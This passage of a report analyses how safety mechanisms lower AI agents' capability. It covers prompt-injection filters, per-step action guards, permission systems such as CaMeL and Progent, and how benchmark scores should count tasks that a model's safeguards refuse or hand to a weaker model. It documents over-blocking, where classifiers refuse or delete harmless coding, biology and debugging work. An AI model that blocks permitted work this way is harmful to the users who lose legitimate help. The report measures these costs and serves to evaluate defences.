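Clean utility and utility under attack also weight the tasks differently. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on 57 AgentDojo tasks. Each task counts once towards clean utility. Under attack, it counts once for every hostile goal paired with it, which is nine times for a banking task, seven for a travel task and five for a Slack task. One agent with a filter called PIGuard had a clean utility of 45.6% and a higher utility, 52.7%, under attacks adapted to the defence. Weighting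 its clean results in the same way as the attacked ones raises its clean utility to 50.4%, so the weights account for about two thirds of the difference.

AgentDyn, a newer benchmark than AgentDojo, has 60 tasks that are more open-ended and involve shopping, everyday errands and GitHub. Safety mechanisms that reduce an agent's capability only slightly on AgentDojo often reduce it far more on AgentDyn.

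### Filters that delete what the agent needs

PIGuard is a small classifier that looks for hostile instructions. Ma and colleagues used it to score every sentence that a tool returned, and deleted the flagged sentences before the agent could read them. With DeepSeek-v4-Pro, the strongest agent model in the study, PIGuard cut clean utility from 89.5% (51 of 57 tasks) to 54.4% (31 of 57). PIGuard had little room to improve security on AgentDojo's standard test, because those attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time even without a defence.

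The average hides large differences between kinds of task. The table gives the number of tasks completed by a smaller model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash.

| Setting | Tasks | Completed without PIGuard | Completed with PIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Slack | 21 | 20 | 9 |
| Travel | 20 | 16 | 1 |
| All | 57 | 51 | 26 |

Errors add up over sentences much as they do over steps. If a filter wrongly deletes 1% of harmless sentences, a page of 100 sentences has a 63% chance of losing at least one. Travel tasks can depend on passages such as hotel reviews, which may be why performance fell most on them. PIGuard caused no loss on banking tasks, so a bank that tested it only on those would have missed the losses elsewhere.

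Two other filters did not lower DeepSeek-v4-Flash's score. The agent scored 89.5% both without a defence and with PromptGuard, another small classifier, but PromptGuard left it almost as vulnerable as before. With DataFilter, a language model that rewrites tool results without the suspicious parts, the agent scored 91.2%, one task more than without a defence. DataFilter stopped most of the standard attacks but few of the ones adapted to it.

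A guard can also greatly reduce the number of tasks a small agent completes. *CTO* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) describes a security model with about 4 billion parameters and a fast component that makes security decisions without generating text. The model completed 23 of 32 benign AgentDojo tasks by text generation alone, but only 13 with the fast component added. On LivePI, another test, the same change reduced completed tasks from 136 to 118 out of 165. The model's general-purpose base had completed 27 of the 32 AgentDojo tasks before security training, so comparing the guarded system with that base would overstate the guard's effect by four tasks.

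### Guards that check each action

Zheng and colleagues developed StepGuard, which checks each tool call before the agent makes it. They ran StepGuard and several other guards with the same agent.

| Guard | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDyn tasks completed | Benign AgentHarm tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.7% | 73.3% | 70.9% |
| TS-Guard | 92.8% | 70.0% | 58.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.0% | 70.0% | 67.3% |
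| ShieldAgent | 85.3% | 70.0% | 18.7% |
| StepGuard | 90.7% | 66.7% | 52.8% |

Three of the four guards appear to improve the agent on AgentDojo. If the test used all 97 tasks, TS-Guard's advantage over no guard is only three tasks, which could easily come from variation between runs. A guard's warning might also help an agent correct a mistake, but the two explanations can't be separated using the totals alone.

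Zheng and colleagues report that StepGuard lowers utility by 2.8 points. That figure is the average of a 1.0-point gain on AgentDojo and a 6.6-point loss on AgentDyn. It leaves out AgentHarm, where the loss was 18.1 points.

The results also show that a guard's error rate on test examples poorly predicts its effect on an agent. StepGuard wrongly flagged 21.6% of safe test examples. If errors were independent and occurred at that rate, about 64% of AgentDojo tasks would have at least one false block, given 4.22 checks per task. Yet the agent completed as many tasks with StepGuard as without a guard. Either ordinary AgentDojo steps must be much easier to judge than the test examples, or the agent must recover from most false blocks.

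False alarms can still reduce how many tasks an agent completes. StepGuard wrongly flagged 24.7% of safe examples before Zheng and colleagues adjusted its training to balance its errors on safe and unsafe actions. With the unadjusted guard, the agent completed 85.3% of AgentDojo tasks and 60.0% of AgentDyn tasks. The adjustment raised these completion rates by 5.4 and 6.7 points but slightly reduced protection.

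### Seven guards on 52 benign tasks

Lin and colleagues compared DreamGuard with six other guards on an agent running on GPT-5.1. They drew 52 benign and 48 unsafe cases from the ASSE-Security collection and allowed the agent at most six steps in each. Their percentages correspond to the following counts.

| Guard | Benign tasks completed, of 52 | Utility | Unsafe cases handled safely, of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
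| None | 49 | 94.23% | 9 |
| DreamGuard | 47 | 90.38% | 35 |
| TS-Guard | 47 | 90.38% | 32 |
| TRACES | 47 | 90.38% | 27 |
| AgentDoG-1.5 | 47 | 90.38% | 15 |
| PolicyGuard | 42 | 80.77% | 24 |
| GuardAgent | 40 | 76.92% | 24 |
| SafePred | 35 | 67.31% | 20 |

On these counts, DreamGuard dominates the other six guards, and TRACES and TS-Guard each dominate PolicyGuard, GuardAgent and SafePred. No guard dominates the unguarded agent, because it completed the most benign tasks.

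Some of the gaps are small enough to be chance. With each of the four guards tied at 90.38%, the agent completed two fewer tasks than without a guard, but an unguarded agent could also lose two tasks on a repeat of the test. DreamGuard's lead over TS-Guard is three unsafe cases, too few to establish a ranking. SafePred's loss of 14 benign tasks and the gap of 20 unsafe cases between DreamGuard and AgentDoG-1.5 are hard to attribute to chance. PolicyGuard's loss of seven tasks is borderline. The four tied guards may still differ in how much they reduce capability, because a test this small could miss a real difference of several percentage points.

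The guards' settings further limit the comparison. Lin and colleagues ran the rivals at their released settings, but set DreamGuard's threshold to allow a false alarm in about 60% of the safe calibration tasks. The agent still finished 47 of 52 benign tasks, so either false alarms were rarer than in calibration or the agent finished despite them. Nobody varied the rivals' thresholds, so a stricter TS-Guard might match DreamGuard's protection while letting the agent finish as many benign tasks. And because the test had a limit of six steps, we can't tell from it how any of these guards would affect a task that takes 50.

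### Restricting what the agent may do

Instead of trying to recognise hostile text or risky actions, some mechanisms limit the agent's permissions or control where information can flow.

CaMeL splits the work between two language models. One writes a program from the user's request and never receives outside material. The other reads the outside material but can't call tools. Before each tool call, CaMeL checks where the inputs came from and whether a written policy allows them to be used that way.

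Progent gives the agent a set of permissions for each task. Either a person writes them, or a language model writes them from the user's request and can update them as the task proceeds. Ordinary software then enforces them. DRIFT plans the agent's sequence of actions in advance and checks departures from the plan. ROPE blocks sensitive tool calls if their key inputs come from outside material instead of the user.

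The table gives clean utility from Ma and colleagues, who ran each combination once.

| Mechanism | AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | AgentDojo, DeepSeek-v4-Flash | AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 89.5% | 46.7% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 45.6% | 25.0% |
| DataFilter | 64.9% | 91.2% | 41.7% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 38.6% | Not tested |
| Progent | 63.2% | 78.9% | 6.7% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 59.6% | 18.3% |
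| ROPE | 59.6% | 73.7% | 43.3% |

Neither approach consistently preserves more capability. Progent reduced capability far less than PIGuard on AgentDojo but far more on AgentDyn, where the agent's completed tasks fell from 28 to 4 out of 60. Even on AgentDojo, Progent's effect depended on the model. Ma and colleagues report a loss of up to 7 points, but their results for DeepSeek-v4-Flash show a loss of 10.6. ROPE preserved the most capability of the restrictive designs on AgentDyn, although four of the study's six researchers also helped to develop ROPE.

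CaMeL had the largest loss on four of the five models in the main AgentDojo comparison, but the loss also varied by task. With GPT-5.4-mini, the agent completed 14 of 20 travel tasks both with and without CaMeL. On Slack tasks, it completed 20 of 21 without CaMeL and 9 with it.

Part of the loss comes from the constraint itself. If a user asks an agent to do everything on an online to-do list, outside material has to determine the agent's actions, which these designs are meant to prevent. Ma and colleagues classed 4 of their 57 AgentDojo tasks and 12 of the 60 AgentDyn tasks as open-ended in this way. Even if Progent had to fail all 12, they would account for only half of the 24 tasks it lost on AgentDyn. In many of the others, the user names the action but leaves the agent to look up details, such as the amount of a bill. A strict rule about outside information may block some of those too,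 while a better policy could recover the rest.

### The work of writing policies

Clean utility doesn't measure the work of setting up a restrictive mechanism. Ma and colleagues could use the CaMeL developers' own policies for AgentDojo, but they didn't test CaMeL on AgentDyn because that would have required writing extensive new policies. They note that AgentDyn's developers had reported a utility of zero for CaMeL with every model. A result like that may reflect missing or unsuitable policies more than what the design could achieve with suitable ones.

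*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes this work in unusual detail. Its mechanism forbids combinations of actions that are harmless separately, such as reading a confidential document and then sending a message outside the company. For AgentDojo's office setting, Muruaga sorted 32 tools into eight classes of action and wrote rules forbidding seven pairs and eight longer sequences. For the banking setting, which has 13 tools, he forbade five pairs and three longer sequences. Each setting also needed keywords for interpreting the user's request.

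With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, this mechanism lowered the task completion rate by 13.9 points across 949 combinations of a user task and a hostile goal. The loss was 8.6 points when the test simulated a person who approved some of the blocked actions, though a real person would have had to spend time on those approvals. Both figures are for utility under attack, so they don't show how much utility is lost when there is no attack.

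SecureGARD automates part of the work. A language model proposes rules based on the agent's past runs, and software accepts only those that pass several checks. Xiong and colleagues obtained 24 rules from AgentDojo this way and used them unchanged on other benchmarks. On AgentDyn, SecureGARD's clean utility with GPT-4o-mini was 20.0%, slightly above DRIFT's 18.3% but less than half the unprotected agent's 46.7%. With the newer Qwen3.8-Flash, it was 26.7%, compared with 73.3% without protection.

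### Reruns and copied figures

Comparisons between mechanisms are more reliable when all of them run on the same agent and tasks. Muruaga reran Progent with handwritten policies on the model he used for his own mechanism. On banking and office tasks, Progent's average completion rate was 1.6 points higher, within the 2-point margin he had set in advance for calling the two equivalent. He published the run files for his own mechanism but not for Progent.

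It is less clear whether Xiong and colleagues reran the methods they compared with SecureGARD. They say that all methods used identical settings and tasks, but their clean-utility figures for GPT-4o-mini on AgentDyn exactly match those of Ma and colleagues for the unprotected agent, Progent and DRIFT. Separate runs could agree by chance, particularly if the agent's behaviour varies little, but both studies could also have taken the figures from the same earlier source.

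The two studies report very different results for Progent on AgentDojo. With GPT-4o-mini, it lowered the score by 3.5 points in the study by Ma and colleagues and by 22.1 points in the one by Xiong and colleagues. Ma and colleagues left out the office tasks because their agents often failed to complete them, and the two studies may also have used different policies. SecureGARD lowered the score by 8.6 points in Xiong and colleagues' study, much less than Progent did there, but a reader who compared that figure with Ma and colleagues' result for Progent could reverse the ranking.

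SecureGARD's AgentDojo result may also be somewhat too high. Xiong and colleagues set aside 40% of the user tasks to learn rules and 10% to check them, but their repeated clean tests used 97 tasks, the size of the whole benchmark. The score therefore seems to include tasks the mechanism had learned from.

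## How should a model be scored when its safeguards pass tasks to a weaker model?

Some safeguards pass a flagged task to a weaker model, which may then finish it. Evaluators must decide whether that counts as a success, and their decision can change a result by tens of percentage points. Anthropic's 2026 Fable and Mythos releases are the best test case because each pair uses the same model with different safeguards. Mythos has looser safeguards and is open only to vetted users.

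### Where a flagged request goes

Besides cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, Fable 5's safeguards cover work on building frontier AI models and attempts to copy Fable by training another model on its answers. For the June launch, Anthropic described three things that could happen to a flagged request:

- In the chat apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answers and the app tells the user.
- In the API, the interface through which other software reaches the model, the request fails by default and returns a reason. Developers can resend it to another model or ask Anthropic's servers to do so.
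- In some other products, Opus takes over automatically, and the session record notes the switch.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that outside testers who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had to search its logs to find out which model had answered. Most testers instead used the API, where they had to choose between a refusal and an answer from Opus.

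The fallback model has also changed. Since Fable 5.1, released in September, Opus 4.8 has handled flagged cybersecurity requests and the newer Opus 5 has handled flagged biology requests. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the November version keeps this arrangement in most apps. A score that includes fallback answers therefore depends on which Opus model gave them.

### Four scoring rules

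| Rule | Name used here | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Count the fallback's answer | Blended score | How well does the product work with fallback on? |
| Count a failure | Solo score | How much of the work does the stronger model finish alone? |
| Drop the task | Answered-only score | How good is the stronger model on the tasks its safeguards let through? |
| Test the less restricted version | Less restricted score | What can the model do with looser safeguards? |

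Suppose a test has 100 tasks and the safeguards divert 20 of them. The stronger model solves 72 of the remaining 80. The weaker model solves 10 of the 20 diverted tasks, and the stronger one would have solved 14. The blended score is 82%, the solo score 72% and the answered-only score 90%. With the safeguards off, the model would score 86%.

The capability cost for someone with fallback on is

capability cost = q · (s − f)

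where q is the share of tasks diverted, s is the stronger model's success rate on those tasks and f is the weaker model's. Here it is 0.2 × (70% − 50%), or 4 points. For someone with no fallback, f is zero and the cost is 14 points. The answered-only score is higher than the score without safeguards because the diverted tasks were harder than the rest.

Only a test of the less restricted version measures s. The other three scores leave it unknown because the stronger model never finishes the diverted tasks.

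Protection and capability loss should also be measured in the same mode. For a launch chart on cybersecurity, Anthropic ran Fable 5 in a mode that blocks flagged requests without passing them to a weaker model, and Fable 5 made no progress on the attack tasks. The June capability scores for Fable 5 generally included answers from Opus 4.8. A user with fallback on gets more capability than in the blocking mode, but also gets whatever help Opus 4.8 gives with attacks.

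### A collapse that the average hides

The benchmarking firm Vals AI found that the API often refused questions about biology and cybersecurity, so it ran the model with Opus 4.8 as a fallback (*Claude Fable 5*, 2026). *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives the results under two rules.

| Test | Blended score | Solo score |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Vals Index | 75.14% | 74.92% |

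On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, counting refusals as failures moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th. The Vals Index, an overall score for economically useful work, fell by only 0.22 points, so a reader who saw only the index would not know that the safeguards had affected the model's science results.

The two GPQA scores also show roughly how many questions the safeguards diverted. Opus 4.8 supplied correct answers to 37.6% of the questions, so the safeguards diverted at least that many. Fable 5 correctly answered 55.6% itself, so the safeguards diverted at most 44.4%.

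Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scored 94.1% on the same questions. Against that baseline, the safeguards lower the score by about 38.5 points without fallback and 0.9 points with it. The true drop with fallback could be zero, because 0.9 points is within the 1.94-point margin Vals AI gives for its blended score and the two organisations ran their tests separately.

But GPQA is a poor test of what a scientist loses. Anthropic calls it saturated, meaning that the best models already score near the top. When both models can answer nearly every question, s − f is small, so handovers barely change the score. On harder research problems, the same handovers could lower the score much more.

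### Sessions, tasks, turns and tokens

Published rates of fallback vary widely, partly because they count different things.

| Model and setting | Unit | Share involving fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, ordinary use | Session | Fewer than 5% |
| Fable 5, Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Task | About 8% |
| Fable 5, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Trial | 20.9% |
| Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Output token | About 4% |
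| Fable 5.1, ProgramBench | Episode | 72% |
| Fable 5.1, ProgramBench | Turn | Under 1% |

The first two rows are compatible because the Intelligence Index combines ten tests rather than sampling ordinary use. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that most of the fallbacks came from scientific questions.

These rates don't measure lost capability, which also depends on how much worse the weaker model does on the diverted tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test across many subjects, the safeguards diverted 9% of the questions. If Fable 5 would have scored 10 points higher than Opus 4.8 on those questions, the safeguards lowered the overall score by 0.9 points. The drop could not have been more than 9 points, even if Opus 4.8 got all of those questions wrong.

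The 4% figure is from Artificial Analysis (2026) and is the share of output that came from the fallback. Long answers count for more in this measure than short ones, so it can't be compared directly with the June figure of 8% of tasks, and the two figures don't show that handovers halved from one model to the other.

In ProgramBench, an agent must rebuild a program from its compiled form and documentation. Anthropic found that the fallback model completed at least one turn in 72% of episodes but under 1% of all turns. Both can be true when episodes are long. If the safeguards had an independent 1% chance of flagging each turn, an episode of about 127 turns would have a 72% chance of at least one handover.

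Scoring by task is crude here. A solo score would count nearly three quarters of the episodes as failures because of a few turns, while a blended score would give Fable 5.1 full credit for episodes that may have succeeded only because Opus 5 took over at a critical point. A tester can also report the share of turns each model handled, but a single turn may affect the outcome more than the hundred before it.

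### SRE Bench and the limits of what two scores reveal

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports an extreme case. On a test called SRE Bench, the fallback assisted in 195 of 262 tasks. The model's score was 22.90% with the assisted successes and 10.69% without them. The percentages correspond to these counts:

| SRE Bench tasks | Number | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 alone | 67 | 28 | 41.8% |
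| Fallback assisted | 195 | 32 | 16.4% |
| All, blended score | 262 | 60 | 22.9% |
| All, solo score | 262 | 28 | 10.7% |

The 41.8% is an accurate estimate of Fable 5.1's ability only if the model would have done equally well on the tasks that the safeguards flagged. It might not have, because the safeguards select tasks by content, and content may be related to difficulty. The 16.4% is no better as an estimate, since it measures how often a task succeeded after a weaker model had done some or all of the work.

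Without further information, we can only bound the model's score with the safeguards off. If it solved the same 28 unassisted tasks, its score would range from 10.7% (28/262) if it failed all 195 fallback-assisted tasks to 85.1% (223/262) if it solved them all. The lower bound rises to 22.9% if we assume that Fable 5.1 would have solved at least as many of the 195 as the fallback-assisted runs did. This assumption is plausible for a stronger model, but the safeguards could still have lowered the score by anywhere from zero to 62 points.

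The same method gives a useful answer when few tasks involve the fallback. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, Vals AI counted 23 assisted tasks out of 267. The blended score was 85.02% and the solo score 79.03%, so Fable 5.1 solved 211 tasks alone and 16 more with help. Solving all 23 would have raised its score to 87.6%. So with fallback on, the safeguards lowered the score by at most 2.6 points, apart from chance variation between runs.

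A small difference between the two scores can come from very few tasks. On Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, Fable 5.1 scored 6.67% under the blended rule and 5.83% under the solo rule. The solo score is one eighth lower, which would be a difference of one task if the test had 120 tasks.

### Why leaving out refusals flatters the model

A score that counts only the tasks a model answered leaves out those where its safeguards hurt its performance. The software company Tessl compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 on 917 scenarios that both models completed. Fable 5 averaged 92.9 and Opus 4.8 averaged 92.0. Tessl warned readers that it had excluded 26 scenarios that Opus completed and Fable refused.

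Those 26 scenarios are under 3% of the total but enough to reverse the ranking. If each refusal scores zero, Fable 5's average falls to 90.3. Opus, which averaged 92 on the other scenarios, then comes out ahead if it averaged more than about 32 on the ones Fable refused.

One partial remedy is to score every model on the same subset of tasks. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks (led by UC Berkeley RDI and the RDI Foundation, according to Snorkel AI), compared models on the tasks that Fable 5's safeguards left alone. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 23.8%, and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8%. This keeps one model from getting an easier test than another, but Fable 5's safeguards still determine which tasks are included.

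The published share of diverted tasks for this test needs caution. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* puts it at about 35%, with a pass rate of 17.6% on diverted tasks and 22.0% overall. But if 35% of tasks passed at 17.6% and the rest at 22.8%, the overall rate would be

0.65 × 22.8% + 0.35 × 17.6% ≈ 21.0%

An overall rate of 22.0% implies that the safeguards diverted only about 15% of tasks. The 35% may count something broader, such as every task flagged in any run, or the overall rate may cover a different set of tasks. The diversion rate is too uncertain to use in calculating how much the safeguards reduce capability.

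Sometimes too few tasks remain for a reliable comparison. The biology software company LatchBio ran Fable 5.1 on its own benchmarks when the model came out. The model answered only 7 of the 100 tasks on one of them, TxBench-PP. LatchBio declined to make a firm numerical comparison with Opus 5 because the samples had shrunk and the two models had attempted problems of different difficulty.

Fable 5.1 nearly always refused work on pathogens, and it often refused to interpret human genomes, for example to assess how a person's genetic variants affect their response to a drug. It never refused tasks on model organisms such as zebrafish and mice. An answered-only score would therefore reflect the model's performance much more accurately for a biologist who works on mice than for one who works on patients.

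### The software around the model

An agent runs inside a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and passes results back to it. LatchBio tested Fable 5.1 on SpatialBench-Verified in two harnesses. The model refused 16.8% of the time in Claude Code and 49.3% of the time in Pi.

If Fable 5.1 solved 70% of the tasks it answered in each harness, its solo score would be about 58% in Claude Code and 35% in Pi. A reader could easily mistake this 23-point gap for a difference between two models. There is no simple correction, because Opus 5 showed the opposite pattern, refusing more often in Claude Code than in Pi on every benchmark outside biosecurity.

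The timing of the refusals suggests that a harness may trigger more of them by putting more raw data into the conversation, although LatchBio did not test this explanation. On biosecurity tests, most refusals came almost at once, which LatchBio attributes to a classifier that reads the request. On the other benchmarks, most came after the model had begun its analysis, and in the median case it had run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens. In 40% of these late refusals, the model had opened an .h5ad file, a format biologists use for single-cell data.

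Late refusals also waste the work done so far. LatchBio recommends turning fallback on for this reason.

### One model under two sets of safeguards

Testing Fable and Mythos on the same tasks and subtracting one score from the other comes closest to measuring how much capability the safeguards remove. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the two versions still share one underlying model. The table lists the pairs of scores Anthropic published from three releases.

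| Release | Benchmark | Mythos | Fable | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | SWE-bench Pro | 80.3% | 80% | 0.3 |
| 5 | SWE-bench Verified | 95.5% | 95% | 0.5 |
| 5 | OSWorld-Verified | 85.0% | 85.0% | 0 |
| 5 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0% | 84.3% | 3.7 |
| 5 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 45% | 42% | 3 |
| 5.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 60.9% | 55.8% | 5.1 |
| 5.2 | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 75.3% | 74.6% | 0.7 |

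The safeguards made almost no difference on the two SWE-bench tests of software engineering or on OSWorld-Verified, which tests computer use. The larger differences were all on command-line work.

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the safeguards passed 20.9% of Fable 5's trials to Opus 4.8 partway through. If they caused the whole 3.7-point gap between Fable 5 and Mythos 5, each handover lowered the chance of success by about 18 points on average. Yet Opus 4.8 scored only 5.3 points below Mythos 5 when it did the whole test itself. The safeguards may have flagged the tasks on which Mythos 5 had its biggest lead, or switching models mid-task may itself lower the chance of success. Chance could also explain the result, because each version had only 445 trials. If the trials were independent, the standard error of the 3.7-point gap would be about 2.3 points.

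The gap on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is better established. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.1 on 66 tasks ten times each and Fable 5.1 fifteen times each, and gives standard errors of 1.6 to 2 points. Independent trials would produce errors of 1.9 points for Mythos and 1.6 for Fable. The standard error of the gap is then

√(1.9² + 1.6²) ≈ 2.5

The gap of 5.1 points is about twice that, so a difference this large would arise by chance roughly one time in 25 if the safeguards had no effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 9.9 points. The safeguards probably do lower the score, but the drop could be very small or nearly twice the published figure.

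Repeated trials of the same task are not independent, since a model solves some tasks nearly every time and others almost never. This makes the gap on these 66 tasks somewhat more certain than the calculation suggests. It is no more certain that the gap would be the same on other command-line tasks, because a few tasks that happen to trigger the safeguards could account for most of it.

In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards triggered by tasks that don't involve cybersecurity. If so, the whole gap is excess cost, because a perfect guard would have let those tasks through.

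The 0.7-point gap for version 5.2 is too small to distinguish from zero. Anthropic put the standard error for each model on Terminal-Bench-Science at 3.5 to 4.5 points in September. The result also comes from a different benchmark, so it doesn't show that the safeguards improved after version 5.1.

### Which version is in the table?

paddo describes the September launch as the first time Anthropic put both versions in one benchmark table. The June system card already had a column for each, but only four rows had a score in both. Humanity's Last Exam had a score only for Mythos 5, and FrontierCode, a coding test, only for Fable 5. A reader who picked the best Claude score from every row would have assembled a product that nobody could use.

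In September, Anthropic's summary table listed Fable 5.1's 56% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 first and put Mythos 5.1's higher score of 61% in brackets. But on the current product page, the Fable 5.2 column shows Mythos 5.2's scores for two cybersecurity tests and one protein design test. Although these scores are clearly labeled as Mythos 5.2's, Fable's safeguards restrict work in both fields, so most customers should not expect those results.

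Scoring rules can also differ within one comparison. In its September results, Anthropic gave both Fable models a zero on OSWorld 2.0 tasks that triggered the safeguards. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, it applied the same rule to Fable 5 but let the fallback model finish the task for Fable 5.1. Fable 5 scored 17.1 and Fable 5.1 scored 31.4, and some of that increase may come from the more generous rule.

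Artificial Analysis avoids part of this confusion by including the test settings in the model's name. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists the model as "Max, Default Fallback", so readers can see both how much effort the model used and how the tester handled flagged requests.

Mythos sometimes runs with safeguards too. Anthropic says the version it uses for capability tests has none, but it ran Mythos 5.1 with every classifier except those for cybersecurity in a test of the model's behaviour. If classifiers are on during a test, Mythos's score would understate what the model can do, and the measured gap would be too small.

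The same behaviour test showed a drawback that task scores don't measure. After a handover, an Opus model continues Fable 5.1's conversation, and it behaves slightly worse on several measures, such as cooperation with misuse. Anthropic notes that the Opus model is also less able to help with anything harmful.

The product page has no such pair of scores for another developer. It gives a score of 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber on a cybersecurity test, but no score for the ordinary GPT-6 Astra to compare it with, and each company's result on that test comes from different tasks. The evidence on how much this kind of handover reduces capability therefore comes almost entirely from one company's products.

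### Before and after a new classifier

Outsiders who can't use Mythos can still compare Fable with itself before and after Anthropic changes its safeguards. The company Mercor tested Fable 5 in June and again in July, after Anthropic had added the classifier that flags harmless coding and debugging more often, and reported the results in *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*.

| Test | June | July | Change in points |
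|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE, integration tasks | 61.33% | 59.33% | −2.0 |
| APEX-SWE, observability tasks | 69.67% | 50.33% | −19.3 |
| APEX-Agents | 43.6% | 43.3% | −0.3 |

The model's overall score on APEX-SWE, which tests software engineering, fell by about 10 points to 54.8%. Nearly all of the loss came from observability tasks, in which the model must find faults using records from a running system. Its score on APEX-Agents, which covers law, banking and consulting, barely changed.

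That contrast makes the classifier the likely cause. If Anthropic had made the model itself worse, scores on the professional tasks would probably have dropped too. The loss is also concentrated in debugging, where Anthropic had said the new classifier would flag more harmless requests.

The size of the loss is surprising, though. Opus 4.8 scored 45.3% on APEX-SWE overall, about 20 points below Fable 5's June result. If the two models were also 20 points apart on observability, the new classifier must have diverted almost all of those tasks to cause a 19.3-point drop. If it diverted fewer, Opus must have been especially weak at them or struggled to take over halfway. Mercor doesn't report how many tasks were handed over, which would settle this.

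Mercor's figures measure only the additional capability loss from the July classifier. Fable 5 already had safeguards in June, so the total loss on APEX-SWE could be larger.

Token counts are a less reliable comparison. Mercor's July article reports that Fable 5 used 1.29 million tokens per run on APEX-Agents, down from 1.37 million in June. But Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) gave the June figure as 924,000. Mercor may have changed how it counts tokens, so the apparent 6% saving should not be counted as offsetting the capability lost to the classifier.

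### Safeguards that testers cannot see

All four scoring rules assume that the tester knows when a safeguard has been triggered. At launch, one of Fable 5's safeguards violated this assumption. Anthropic's original system card described measures that would make the model less effective at frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models. Unlike the safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, these measures would not be visible to the user.

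The model kept answering, but Anthropic changed its capabilities while it ran. A researcher who got a poor answer could not tell whether the model had reached its limit or a safeguard had weakened it. A tester could not count the affected tasks as failures or drop them, because nothing marked them. A blended score would have included the loss in capability, but a tester could have detected that loss only by comparing the model with an unaffected version.

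Hidden safeguards also mislead people who never run a benchmark. Someone who unknowingly gets a deliberately weakened answer may rely on it, when a visible refusal would have let them switch to another model. The argument for hiding a safeguard is that a visible one shows people when to try a different wording. Anthropic said the measures were meant to avoid speeding up rival developers who might lack adequate safeguards, and were narrow enough to leave most AI research unaffected.

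Anthropic reversed the decision within two days. By 11 June, it had replaced the hidden measures with a visible handover to an Opus model and rewritten the system card to match. Testers could then identify the affected tasks in the same way as those flagged for biology or cybersecurity. Any result on AI development tasks from the first two days may have come from a weakened model, and testers can't tell from the answers whether it did.

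## When is a reported cost, or a reported absence of cost, believable?

A comparison with a sensible baseline can still mislead if the researchers treat the two systems unequally or run too few tests. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, found such problems in studies of safe reinforcement learning. They reran published experiments with the original code and found comparisons that favoured the safe method. Correcting for this removed almost all the claimed improvements.

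### Unequal comparisons

Hamilton and colleagues describe three faults:

- Only the safe agents started from a narrower range of conditions, so the ordinary agents had to solve a harder problem.
- The simulation continued after a crash, so the ordinary agents also had to learn how to recover from something that would end a real flight.
- The researchers tuned their own method and left the ordinary one at its default settings.

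Each fault makes the safe method's capability cost look smaller than it is, or even negative. Hamilton and colleagues also criticise studies that use poor performance measures or show only one training run, which lets researchers pick their best run. They don't name the studies they reran or say how many there were, so readers can't tell how common the problem was.

"Run time assurance" is an aerospace term for shields and safety filters. To test its effects fairly, Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents, ten for each of 88 combinations of task, learning algorithm, shield and training method. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. Each agent then attempted its task 100 times with the shield on and 100 times with it off. The table gives results for two-dimensional docking with the PPO algorithm and a shield that switches to a backup controller.

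| Training | Docked, shield off | Docked, shield on | Return, shield off | Return, shield on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield, no penalty | 47.4% | 59.6% | −19.6 | −25.5 |
| No shield, penalty for violations | 68.3% | 67.2% | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Shield, no penalty | 83.2% | 85.3% | −18.3 | −22.5 |
| Shield, penalty for interventions | 89.2% | 88.2% | 2.1 | 2.1 |

The shield's apparent effect on capability depends on which agents it protects and which score is used. It raised the success rate by 12.2 points for the agents in the first row and lowered it by 1.0 point for those in the last row. In the first row, the shield lowered the return even though it raised the success rate, probably because the return includes safety penalties and the shielded flights lasted longer.

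Across their experiments, Hamilton and colleagues conclude that a simple penalty for violations was the most effective training method, although with PPO, combining the penalty with a shield often did better. This fits the Crazyflie drone results, where a simple penalty achieved much of the gain from training with a filter.

Some agents came to depend on the shield. Agents trained without a penalty, using a shield that simulates the backup manoeuvre, docked 92% of the time with the shield on and 34% with it off. The study reports a standard deviation of 47 percentage points for the 34%, but the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome follows from its success rate, so it doesn't show whether all ten agents docked about a third of the time or a few docked almost every time.

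The study's comparison of two learning algorithms, PPO and SAC, is uneven. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that PPO gains more from a shield, but they acknowledge that the designers of the docking tasks chose the reward values with PPO in mind. In the two-dimensional task with the first shield, SAC agents docked less than 6% of the time regardless of how they had trained, so those results provide little evidence of how much a shield could help SAC.

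### Later studies of shields

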